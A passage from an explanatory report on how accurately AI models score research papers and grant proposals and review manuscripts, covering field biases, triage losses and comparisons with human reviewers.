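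Clinical medicine, however, seems to be difficult for AI to judge in more than one study. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) compared AI scores with REF grades for departments' research environments rather than their papers. Correlations in most fields were between 0.65 and 0.80, with the highest in sociology (0.79), but the correlation was only 0.30 in clinical medicine and was not significant in classics. Accuracy therefore does not simply fall from the natural sciences to the social sciences and humanities.

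### Possible reasons for the differences

The most directly supported explanation is that models are biased towards some kinds of research. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) used two models to score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B tended to score work on viruses, genes and cells higher, and work with patients, students and questionnaires lower. The word "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the articles that scored above the median and 3.2% of those below it. Similar patterns appeared within single journals, so differences in quality between journals cannot fully explain them.

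This pattern could reflect real differences in quality, and REF experts also tended to give lower grades to qualitative and educational research. But the two models disagreed systematically. GPT-OSS-120B scored virus research relatively higher, while Gemma 3 scored machine learning and randomised trials relatively higher. Thelwall points out that at least one of the models must therefore be biased.

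The same preference might explain the weak results in clinical medicine. Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that clinical researchers describe their findings cautiously because doctors may act on them. One trial abstract says that a procedure "might be a useful adjunctive therapy" for high blood pressure, while a more theoretical paper in the same field promises "significant insight" into how the body responds to low blood sugar. A model that sees only abstracts could easily score cautiously worded papers too low. In the follow-up, *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT* (Thelwall, Jiang and Bath, 2025), ChatGPT 4o-mini gave relatively high scores to theoretical biology and lower ones to studies with patients, which fits this explanation.

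Abstracts may also be more informative in some fields than in others. Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, argue that health research is easier to assess than most because it contains little abstract theory and its importance is often clear from the abstract. They did not test this idea, and their 2,780 papers all came from health and life sciences. They found no clear advantage for models that reason at length before answering, perhaps because an abstract contains too little to reason about.

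Disputed standards are another plausible cause of lower accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worst in fields with competing interpretations because they have no consensus to imitate. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, found some support for this within machine learning. They had four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, score 7,083 conference submissions. The models ranked papers on the social ethics of AI less accurately than papers on most other topics. Human reviewers also agreed less about the ethics papers, and their averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.60, compared with 0.73 for papers on generative models (systems that produce text or images).

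Disagreement between reviewers can explain only part of such a gap. Even a perfect assessor's correlation with the averaged ratings could reach only 0.78 for ethics and 0.85 for generative models (the square roots of the reliabilities). If a model understood both topics equally well and had a correlation of 0.42 on generative models, reviewers' disagreement alone would lower this to about 0.38 on ethics. The high correlation in sociology and the trained model's 62% on social scientists' feasibility ratings are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory, although the trained model may have learned each scientist's preferences rather than a shared standard.

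Scarce training data can make a specialised assessor less accurate. Chemistry had the fewest papers in the survey, and a model trained only on chemists' ratings got 48% of pairs right on feasibility, against 59% for the model trained on all four fields. In biology, where ratings were plentiful, the specialised model did better. Examples from other fields cannot always make up for missing data, since the EDB-Bio models lost almost all of their improvement in ranking when they were applied to an unfamiliar area of biology. These results concern the supply of expert ratings and measured outcomes for training. They do not show that general models are worse in fields with fewer published papers, and testing that would require comparing many fields of different sizes.

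The remaining two explanations, unpublished failures and unwritten laboratory knowledge, are plausible but largely untested. Scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished, so a model may have read about a method's one success but none of its nine failures. Bao and colleagues add that laboratories keep informal "tacit kill lists" of ideas they have given up on. Their evidence is indirect: all the models they tested proposed hypotheses of no effect less often than human scientists did. This is consistent with training on mostly positive results, but it concerns what models propose, not how accurately they judge. A shortage of published null results also does not explain the differences between fields, because the share of abstracts that report no null finding is similar in medicine (74%) and social science (77%).

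Unwritten practical knowledge, such as how to keep a sensitive material dry or which cell line tends to die, should matter most in laboratory work. It is therefore an unlikely reason for the low ratings in social science, though social scientists also have practical knowledge about recruiting participants or gaining access to a school. A laboratory could test both explanations by giving a model its notebooks and records of failed experiments, then checking whether the model predicts new results better than an identical model without them.

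### Two fields in one ranking

Funders that cover many fields may see only one overall accuracy figure for an assessor. This can hide a serious problem. Suppose a funder can afford four of eight proposals, half in virology and half in nursing, and that two in each field would succeed. A model gives them these scores out of ten:

| Field | Proposals that would succeed | Proposals that would fail |
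|---|---|---|
| Virology | 9, 8 | 7, 6 |
| Nursing | 5, 4 | 3, 2 |

Within each field, the model ranks every success above every failure, but it scores virology four points too high relative to nursing. If the funder ranks all eight proposals together and takes the top four, it funds only virology, and two of the four projects fail. Taking the best two from each field instead would fund four successes. The overall discrimination is 0.75 (12 of 16 pairs in the right order), which doesn't show that the model ranks perfectly within each field or that a combined ranking would exclude nursing.

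An assessor can also score better overall without being able to choose between proposals in the same field. Suppose that 8 of 10 virology projects succeed but only 2 of 10 nursing projects do. A model that gives every virology proposal 0.8 and every nursing proposal 0.2 has an overall discrimination of 0.80, counting ties as half. Because its scores differ only by field, a funder with a separate budget for each field would do no better using them than drawing lots.

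In Thelwall's study of 104,187 papers, REF experts gave engineering an average score of 3.24 and history 2.84. Gemma 3's averages were 2.59 for engineering and 2.70 for history, which reversed the order of the two fields. Different panels graded the two subjects, and their standards may not match exactly. Even so, a combined ranking by Gemma 3 would favour history far more than the experts' grades do.

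Adjusting all the scores in the same way does not correct errors that vary by topic. Qin and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to match the human reviewers' overall average and spread. All four models still scored papers on the mathematical theory of learning 0.36 to 0.62 points too low on a ten-point scale, even though they ranked papers within that topic relatively well. Papers on the social ethics of AI still scored too high.

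A funder can avoid the problem by ranking each field separately and deciding by other means how much money each field gets. If it wants a combined ranking, it could subtract each field's average score from the scores of that field's proposals, but this treats all fields as equally strong. In the example where 80% of virology projects and 20% of nursing projects succeed, the adjustment would erase a real difference. The funder needs expert grades or project results from each field to distinguish a model's bias from a real difference between fields.

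## AI scores for real grant proposals

Anyone can give a model a published paper to score, but grant proposals are confidential. They contain unpublished ideas that a rival could use, and funders rarely release rejected proposals. Wellcome's *Funders joint statement* forbids reviewers from putting applications into generative AI tools. When the Estonian Research Council announced a test of AI assessment, a vice-rector at the University of Tartu objected that the council had not said whether outside AI companies would process the applications, according to ERR News' *Prorector*.

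The few existing studies depended on unusual access to proposals. Sweden's freedom of information law gave researchers access to one set of old proposals, and staff at a US laboratory could use their own facility's records. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the country's research councils, let outside researchers work on recent applications. UKRI had a practical reason to help, since its applications rose by more than 80% over seven years while the number of grants it funded halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*.

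### Applications to two UK councils

Thelwall and colleagues studied 2,267 applications from four open calls in 2023. ESRC, which also paid for the study, ran two of the calls, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) ran the other two. The applications stayed on a secure system with no internet connection, so the researchers could use only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. They tested six: Google's Gemma 3 in four sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each with 32 billion parameters.

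The prompts used the councils' criteria and the 1-to-6 scale that reviewers use. Each Gemma model scored every proposal ten times, with the prompt worded slightly differently each time, and the researchers averaged the results. Averaging can separate proposals that might get the same score on a single run. For example, a proposal that gets 4 four times and 5 once averages 4.2, slightly above one that gets 4 every time. The reasoning models ran slowly, so they scored each proposal only five times.

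All the models gave higher scores than the reviewers, and nearly all the models' scores fell within a narrow range. In the larger ESRC call, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.09 with a standard deviation of 0.83, while the best model, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 4.86 with a standard deviation of 0.25. If both sets follow a bell curve, ESRC's usual cut-off of 4.5 would exclude about 69% of the proposals by the reviewers' scores and about 7% by the model's. The study therefore compared only how the models and people ranked the proposals.

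Gemma 3 27B's ranking had a mean correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and 0.17 with the panel members' average scores. If the reviewers' averages are right, someone using the model to pick the better of two proposals would choose correctly 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the call.

Averages are easier to match than single scores, so the fairer comparison is with individual people.

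| Call | Model with one reviewer | Reviewers with each other | Model with one panellist | Panellists with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 (524 proposals) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 (709) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 (282) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC 2 (752) | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model came fairly close to an ordinary reviewer. If each reviewer's score is a shared judgement of merit plus random error, a single reviewer correlates with the shared judgement at √0.242 = 0.49, and the model does at 0.186 / 0.49 = 0.38. The shared judgement may be wrong, since it includes any bias reviewers share.

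The gap is much wider for panellists, but part of it has little to do with skill. Panellists read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so they agree with each other partly because they have read the same reviews, which the model did not see. They also score only shortlisted proposals, which are more alike and harder to rank. Even so, a funder gains little from a score that barely follows the panel's opinion of those proposals.

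### What the UK test leaves open

The model also had less to read than the reviewers. UKRI supplied only the "vision" and "approach" sections of each application, without the summary or the sections on the team, costs, ethics and data management. The researchers still asked the model about all of these, to keep its task the same as the reviewers'. They regard their correlations as conservative because the model lacked these sections.

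The models were also modest, with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and the study provides no direct evidence of how those would perform. Size seemed to help within the Gemma family, where the smallest model did much worse than the largest. But the two reasoning models were slightly bigger than the largest Gemma and consistently agreed less with reviewers' scores. On published REF papers, ChatGPT 4o had only a small lead over Gemma 3. A much better model might therefore improve the result by less than its reputation suggests, though nobody has tested a current one on these proposals.

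The scores also do not isolate feasibility. The long EPSRC prompt covered the feasibility of the approach, but also its importance, timeliness and benefits to society, and a single score had to reflect them all. A model could reach a correlation of 0.26 by identifying fashionable topics, without ever detecting that a plan cannot work.

### Swedish fellowships and the value of a summary

An older set of proposals gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, used 142 applications for medical research fellowships in Sweden in 1994. They scanned the printed forms, had Gemma 3 27B translate the Swedish ones and checked every translation. Six open-weight models scored the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence from 0 to 4. The prompt repeatedly gave the year to make the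 models less likely to mark down proposals for being out of date.

The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' overall scores. The highest correlation was 0.33, from Gemma 3 27B when it read only the title and summary. With the full text, its correlation was 0.24. Four other models produced usable scores from both versions, and three of them also did slightly better with summaries, while the fourth did equally well. With only 142 proposals, these differences could easily be due to chance, and Sandström and Thelwall conclude that neither version is clearly better.

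Still, the full text should have helped, because a proposal's summary seldom explains how the applicant will obtain samples or control for errors, and those details often decide whether a project can work. If a model ranks proposals just as well without them, it is probably responding to the topic and the general approach. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses". The models' scores for the applicant's competence also suggest guessing, because they generally had a weak positive correlation with the experts' scores even though the models saw only the text of the proposal.

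There are more charitable explanations. The full texts lacked their figures, and small models may miss the main points of a long document. Good applicants may also write good summaries, in which case a summary is real evidence of quality. Planting a known flaw in a proposal and checking whether the score drops is a more direct test than scoring either the full text or the summary.

Human agreement was higher in Sweden. Two panels had scored 26 of the applications, and their scores correlated at 0.62, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 0.3 to 0.8. The experts' scores are also a questionable standard. In a 1997 analysis of the same competition, Wennerås and Wold found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive the same scores. The models did not see applicants' personal details, so they had less opportunity to repeat that bias, and any bias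 in the experts' scores would have made the models look less accurate.

### Higher agreement at a neutron facility

Much stronger results came from the Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, where scientists compete for time on instruments that study materials with neutron beams. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to rank past proposals for three instruments over 20 rounds. The correlation between the LLM and human rankings varied from 0.2 to 0.8 across rounds and was typically around 0.6.

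Their method differed from scoring proposals one at a time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read two proposals together and chose the better one, and it did this for every possible pair in a round. A round of 50 proposals needs 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 comparisons. A standard formula then turned the wins and losses into a strength *s* for each proposal, such that the chance of proposal *i* beating proposal *j* is

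*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

If one proposal has a strength of 3 and another has a strength of 1, the first should win three out of four comparisons. Direct comparison avoids bunched scores because the model has to pick a winner unless it declares a tie.

The task was probably easier as well. All the proposals in a ranking were for the same instrument and ran to about two pages, whereas a UK research council's open call can cover a whole discipline. The model was also told to judge scientific merit and to assume that the facility's own scientists had already checked feasibility, so the high correlations are not evidence that a model can tell whether an experiment would work.

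Some of the agreement comes from how Ding and colleagues handled ties. They ordered proposals with the same human score by the model's scores, and proposals with the same model score by the human scores. If the experts' scores fell into five equal groups and the model's scores were random, the "human" order within each group would be the model's order, and the two rankings would correlate at about 0.2 instead of about zero. The size of the effect in the real data depends on how many ties there were, which the paper does not report.

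The paper also reports that the correlations rise to at least 0.5 when the 10% of proposals with the largest disagreements are left out. This deserves little weight, because doing the same with two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of about 0.2. A committee might well want to look at the proposals left out, but excluding them from the analysis removes the cases in which a funder most needs to know who was right.

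Ding and colleagues calculated where the accepted proposals that led to papers stood in the model's ranking and in the human experts' ranking. On their scale, 1 is the top, and a ranking unrelated to publications would average about 0.5. On one instrument, the model's ranking scored 0.48 and the human ranking 0.47. On another, they scored 0.54 and 0.51. The model was no worse than the experts at picking productive experiments, but neither was noticeably better than chance.

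Each AI comparison of two proposals cost less than half a cent, against an estimated $55 for an expert's review. For 70 proposals, all 2,415 pairwise comparisons would cost about $11, while one human review of each proposal would cost about $3,800.

### How many good proposals triage would lose

At that price, the obvious use for a weakly predictive score is triage. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and rejects the 200 with the lowest AI scores before any expert reads them. Some of the 100 proposals that experts would have rated highest will be among those 200.

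To estimate how many, let *X* be a proposal's AI score and *Y* the experts' average score, both in standard deviations from the mean, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. The lowest 20% of AI scores are those below -0.84, and the experts' top tenth have scores above 1.28. The share of the top tenth that the funder loses is

P(*X* < -0.84 | *Y* > 1.28).

For any given *Y*, the AI score has a mean of *rY* and a standard deviation of √(1 - *r*²). Proposals in the top tenth have an average *Y* of about 1.75. With *r* = 0.26, the AI score for a proposal with that *Y* has a mean of 0.26 × 1.75 = 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.97. The cut-off of -0.84 is therefore (0.46 + 0.84) / 0.97 = 1.34 standard deviations below the mean, and about 9% of a normal distribution lies below that point. Repeating the calculation for every *Y* above 1.28 and averaging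 the results also gives 9%. With *r* = 0.17, the loss is about 12%.

| Who or what does the triage | Correlation | Top tenth lost when rejecting 20% | Top tenth lost when rejecting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Model, against panel averages | 0.17 | 12% | 38% |
| Model, against reviewer averages | 0.26 | 9% | 32% |
| Model, against reviewers' shared judgement | 0.38 | 5% | 24% |
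| One human reviewer, against the shared judgement | 0.49 | 3% | 17% |

The last two rows use the earlier estimates to correct for random error in the reviewers' scores. The model does better in these rows because some proposals reached the observed top tenth by luck. The rows also show that a single human reviewer doing the same triage would lose some of the best proposals, though clearly fewer than the model.

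The share of proposals rejected matters more than any plausible improvement in the model. *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that CRANE, a UKRI-supported network, used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call, then agreed to redo the review after academics objected. Nobody has published the tool's accuracy. If the tool performed like Gemma 3 27B, it would have rejected around a third of the proposals that experts liked best.

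The calculation leaves out several things a funder would need to know. Using a single correlation assumes the model is equally accurate at every level of quality, but triage depends only on the bottom of the ranking. Human reviewers agree more about weak proposals than strong ones, and if models also recognise weak proposals more easily, the real losses would be smaller. The 0.17 figure comes only from shortlisted proposals, so it is probably too low for a full applicant pool. But the calculation also assumes that losses are spread evenly across subjects. If a model marks down qualitative research, as some did with published papers, most of the nine lost proposals in every hundred could come from the same few departments year after year. All the figures also assume the experts were right, so the table cannot show how many rejected projects would have succeeded.

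*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) reports a screening test in India in which an unnamed language model decided which of 959 proposals fitted the priorities of a national call. The model rejected 175 of the 323 proposals that a committee had selected for expert review. A simple search, using keywords chosen by hand by people who knew the call, rejected 68 of the same 323.

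The test covered the proposals' fit to the call, not their quality, and the model worked alongside strict rules that excluded certain phrases. The model rejected 75% of proposals, compared with 61% for the keyword search, so some of its extra mistakes came from being stricter. A looser prompt might have avoided many of these mistakes. Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that screening should lean towards letting proposals through, because experts can still reject weak ones later.

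### The case for limited uses

Thelwall and colleagues suggest three uses for the model that would not replace panels: triage, standing in for one of the initial reviewers, and checking for proposals that all the reviewers may have misjudged. For triage, they point to the Spanish foundation La Caixa, where people check the proposals that the AI marks as weak. This check makes triage much less risky, because a strong proposal is lost only if the human readers misjudge it too.

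The case for replacing one reviewer with a model is stronger than the low correlations suggest. Reviewers are hard to find, and Sandström and Thelwall cite a private estimate that nine out of ten people decline when UKRI asks them to review. Under the same assumptions as before, the average of two human reviewers correlates at 0.62 with the reviewers' shared judgement, and the average of three at 0.70. Adding Gemma 3 27B to two reviewers, with its scores rescaled to the same spread as theirs, would raise the correlation to 0.66. The model would therefore add about half as much as a third reviewer, at almost no cost and without a wait of months for a reply. This estimate assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors, and it leaves out the written comments, which applicants and panels also use.

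Small grants are another reasonable candidate, since expert time can cost more than a bad decision. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that decisions made with AI support were "on par" with human reviewers' at a tenth of the cost. However, this is a funder's account of its own process, which handles only a little over 70 letters of interest a year.

AI scores are less convincing as a tie-breaker, because a model is worst at separating proposals with similar scores. Sandström and Thelwall think AI scores could settle the order of such proposals, and Thelwall and colleagues raise the possibility of using them where funders now draw lots. But with a correlation of 0.17, a model would choose the panel's preferred proposal from a pair about 55% of the time. A lottery does only slightly worse and gives every tied applicant the same chance, whereas a model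 biased towards certain topics would break ties against the same people each time.

UKRI may soon have better evidence from a planned retrospective trial, which will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions UKRI's panels made. The most useful figure it could publish is the number of funded proposals that the AI scored in the lowest fifth, broken down by field. That would directly measure how much funded research triage would have screened out, without assuming a bell curve.

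## AI reviews of finished papers compared with human reviews

A finished paper gives a reviewer more evidence than a grant proposal does, because it reports results and often comes with data and code. Besides giving a verdict, the review lists criticisms for the authors to answer, and these can improve a paper even if the verdict is wrong. People who compare AI and human reviews side by side now often prefer the AI ones, but their preference does not show whether an editor who relied on AI reviews would publish fewer wrong papers.

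### Reviews that former editors preferred

Gary King and Steven Worthington (2026) of Harvard University compared AI reviews with human reviews from their service, rapidPeer, which pays academics to review drafts before journal submission. King and Worthington say that editors of major journals rate rapidPeer's reviews among the best they have seen. According to Times Higher Education, they took 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers that ranged from statistical analyses to purely qualitative work, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a review to match each one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged each pair by rapidPeer's own criteria and preferred the AI review every time. Three former editors of leading journals judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of their judgements, or 26 out of 30 if each editor judged all ten.

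Ten pairs is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance, even counting the three editors' opinions on each pair as one. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods, theory and use of sources. King had expected the study to justify human reviewing and now plans to change what rapidPeer does.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that, after an official trial at a large AI conference, survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on technical accuracy, among other criteria. In an experiment covered by Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors that researchers had planted in papers on clinical trials. Human reviewers found 27% in a 2008 study, although nobody had asked them to list every error and many may have stopped at the first fatal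 one.

King and Worthington think some journals could stop routinely using human reviewers. An author would run the paper through the journal's official AI prompt and submit it with the AI review and a reply to that review. The editor could then run private prompts and ask for a human review only if it seemed necessary. King imagines the process taking a week and a half. He also thinks that human reviewers soften their comments to avoid giving offence, and that AI "takes away that sycophancy".

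They also warn that AI favours conventional and majority ideas, so it could push papers, and science as a whole, towards the same arguments and conclusions. King asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what good science is. An editor's private prompts would not fully solve this problem if they went to the same model as the official prompt.

### What the judges could not see

The political scientist Musgrave points out that neither the editors nor GPT-5.5 had the papers. They could tell whether a criticism was clear and specific, but often not whether it was true. For example, if a review complains that a survey left out non-voters, a judge without the paper cannot check. Musgrave therefore thinks the study may have measured the form of the reviews more than the judgement behind them.

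Musgrave also objects that King and Worthington ran no placebo test to separate style from substance, although they acknowledge that AI models tend to prefer AI-written text. The missing test casts more doubt on GPT-5.5's perfect score than on the editors' 87%. His other objection is that King and Worthington scored the reviews against a fixed list of criteria, which rewards covering everything on the list. He thinks the best human reviewers concentrate on the few points that matter most.

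To test whether judges prefer AI reviews for their accuracy, the researchers could replace the main criticisms in an AI review with false ones in the same style. If judges still preferred it to the human review, their preference would be weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers could also rewrite the human reviews in the AI's format, without changing their content, and see how much of the AI's lead remained.

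Musgrave grants that an AI reviewer can draw on more literature than any person, reads the last page as carefully as the first, and costs cents. He also gave King and Worthington's paper to Claude Opus 5.5, which criticised it for drawing too broad a conclusion from a small sample. Musgrave decided for himself which criticisms to accept, but the review helped him find real weaknesses in the paper, which supports part of King and Worthington's argument.

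A review that reads better does not necessarily lead to a better decision. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, and 20 of them contain an error that invalidates the main result. One reviewer writes long, well-organised reports and catches the error in 10 papers. Another writes blunt half-page reports and catches it in 15. Someone who compared the reports without reading the papers might well prefer the long ones every time, but an editor who relied on the long reports would publish ten papers with invalid results instead of five.

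### Checking each criticism against the paper

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) avoided the main weakness of the Harvard study by having scientists check the reviews against the papers. It used 82 papers whose first submitted versions and original human reviews were public, all from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all about a year old now, reviewed those first versions. The models could open the supplementary files and code and search the web, except for the publisher's sites.

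The researchers split all the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating the criticisms of papers in their own subfields. A criticism counted as correct if the problem it described existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. The scientists then rated whether each correct criticism was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

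| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more useful. About 70% of GPT-5.2's correct criticisms (60/86) were also significant and well supported, compared with about 52% of the best human's (48/92). The other two models also scored higher than the best human in the last column, but those differences could be due to chance.

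These percentages partly reflect a difference in the instructions. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and often included typos and small requests. The limit probably raised the AI percentages by making the models keep only their strongest points, although Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap for the AI. The best human reviewers made 544 criticisms that earned full marks, about twice as many as GPT-5.2's 259. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 at least matched the best human on 49% of papers.

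The AI's advantage also comes largely from the ratings of significance, which were the least consistent. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60%. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, at least by the time they compared whole reviews, and this could have biased them for or against the AI.

Some of the AI errors would have been easy for an editor to catch. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine particles there. The paper contained an equation for this correction, with several lines of explanation. Kim and colleagues think the agents lose track of such details when summarising many long files.

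Other errors are harder for a non-specialist to spot because the criticism is true. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper from CERN for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. An editor from another field could have mistaken this ordinary practice for a serious fault. Errors of this kind were the most common complaint about the AI reviews, followed by unreasonable or excessively harsh demands.

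The models were best at laborious checks, such as finding statistical problems, contradictions between sections and faults in the code. For a paper on simulating electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 compared an equation with the submitted code and showed that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had used. No other reviewer noticed this. The expert was impressed and admitted to rarely reading code because it takes so long. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) found a similar pattern in 72 graduate students' data-analysis projects. The AI reviewers caught programming errors and invalid methods that the human reviewers, who were other students, often missed. The AI reviewers were worse than the students at interpreting the statistics and at criticism that needed knowledge of the subject.

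An accurate review can also miss most of what is wrong with a paper. Kim and colleagues turned their data into a benchmark, with an AI judge in place of the scientists, and used it to test newer models. Of GPT-5.4's criticisms, 94% were correct, significant and well supported, but they covered only 27% of the human criticisms to which the scientists had given full marks. Claude Opus 4.7 covered 39%, but only 71% of its own criticisms met the same standard. Human reviewers also miss many problems. In the main study, a second human reviewer raised only 26% of the first one's criticisms, about the same share as a single AI reviewer did.

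An AI review therefore seems most useful as an addition to human reviews. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were points no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of these were correct. A second or third AI review would add less, because the models' criticisms overlapped far more than the human reviewers' did.

The study cannot show whether AI reviews would improve decisions about what to publish, because journals eventually published all 82 papers. Most papers have real faults, and a reviewer who lists them accurately may still misjudge whether they are serious enough to justify rejection.

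### Ratings compared with conference decisions

Computer science conferences publish reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so researchers can compare AI ratings with actual decisions. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading AI conferences. Most models gave higher ratings than the human reviewers, especially to weaker papers. On the ICLR 2025 papers, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B averaged 1.8 points above the human reviewers on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.5 points below them. A typical paper with a human average of 5.5 would therefore get about 7.3 from Llama and 5.0 from GPT-5.4. If the conference accepted every paper rated above 6, this paper's acceptance would depend on which model rated it.

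Regression to the mean probably explains some of the high scores that AI models give weak papers. A paper with a very low average human score has often been unlucky with its reviewers, so any new reviewer, human or AI, would tend to score it higher. A new reviewer would likewise tend to score the top papers lower. This effect cannot explain why a model's ratings are too high on average across all the papers.

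The models also stressed different faults from human reviewers, who complained more about unclear writing and organisation. The share of criticisms about these problems was 15 percentage points higher in human reviews than in GPT-5.4's. Several models put more weight than people did on whether others could reproduce the work. Most of the models wrote two to three times as much as the human reviewers, who averaged 155 words, and most stated more confidence in their ratings. Longer, more confident reviews may look more authoritative to an editor, but in this benchmark they often came with inflated scores.

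Conference decisions are an unreliable standard. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. In 2021 they reached different decisions on 23% of papers overall, so they agreed on 77%. If both committees accepted the same share of papers, these figures imply the share was about 23%. A program that rejected every paper would then have matched either committee about 77% of the time.

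High agreement with past decisions is therefore weak evidence that an AI reviewer can recognise good work. Even perfect agreement would not show that it can tell whether a paper is correct, because committees rarely repeat the experiments. *PaperCritic* (2026), which introduces an AI reviewer trained to assess soundness, advises against accepting a paper based on its reviews alone.

### One score for 57,455 preprints

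Some AI assessments reduce a paper to a single number. QED Science (2026), a company co-founded by the molecular biologist Oded Rechavi, scored 57,455 biology papers posted on the preprint server bioRxiv between May 2025 and April 2026 and published the top 574 as "The 1%". The company's software removes the authors' names and institutions, breaks each paper into claims and assesses the evidence for each claim. The QED Score is a weighted combination of originality and validity, so a careful study that confirms an earlier result could score lower than a more original one with weaker evidence.

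To validate the QED Score, the company compared the scores of almost 3,000 preprints with the rank of the journals that later published them, and found a positive correlation. According to The Scientist, it then paired preprints that scored highly but appeared in low-ranking journals with preprints that scored poorly but appeared in high-ranking ones. Experts read these pairs, were told not to look up the journals, and agreed with the score 75% of the time.

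Spichak's *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* gives a lower figure. The company sent experts 100 cases of disagreement. They reached a confident verdict on 70 and agreed with the score "more than 64%" of the time. The two figures could both be right if experts favoured the score in 45 of the 70 cases, journal rank in 15 and neither in ten (45/70 is 64% and 45/60 is 75%), but this is a guess. Either way, the score did better than journal rank on these pairs.

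The biologist Blekhman points out in *My Peer Review of The 1%* that journal rank is an easy standard to beat, because scientists already regard it as a poor measure of quality. He would rather see the score compared with independent expert reviews. The test also favoured the score because the experts and the software both assessed the preprint, while a journal may have accepted a revised version. The company chose only pairs where the score and journal rank disagreed, so it could not learn how often both were wrong about the same paper.

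The company also reports that 12.9% of high-scoring papers appeared in lower-ranked journals, and treats this as evidence against journal rank as a measure of quality. The argument is circular because it assumes that the high scores were right. The same figure would result if the journals had noticed weaknesses that the software missed.

QED Science has a commercial interest in these results because it sells insights to industry, though it gives researchers free access. It also chose the papers for the validation, recruited the experts and reported the outcome. Some of the scientists quoted in The Scientist had helped to test or refine the tool, and one of them had a preprint in the top 1%. The tool already has a wide reach, partly through a pilot that lets authors send it their preprints directly from bioRxiv and usually get a report within about half an hour, according to bioRxiv's *q.e.d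 Science* (2025). None of this proves the score wrong, but the code is proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the method to check it.

A. Sina Booeshaghi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, examined QED's white paper and found the correlations with later publication "inconsistent and noisy", although Rechavi calls them decent. Booeshaghi also ran the white paper through QED's tool, which gave it 46 out of 100. That score proves little, because QED built the tool for biology papers.

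QED Science has already used the ranking to compare funders. It reports that 9 of 32 papers (28%) supported by the small Mathers Foundation reached the top 1%, compared with 2% of those supported by NIH. Rechavi says that the score is not meant to replace peer review and cannot capture everything about a paper. Blekhman worries that funders and hiring committees will use it as a filter despite the company's caveats.

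### Redoing the analysis

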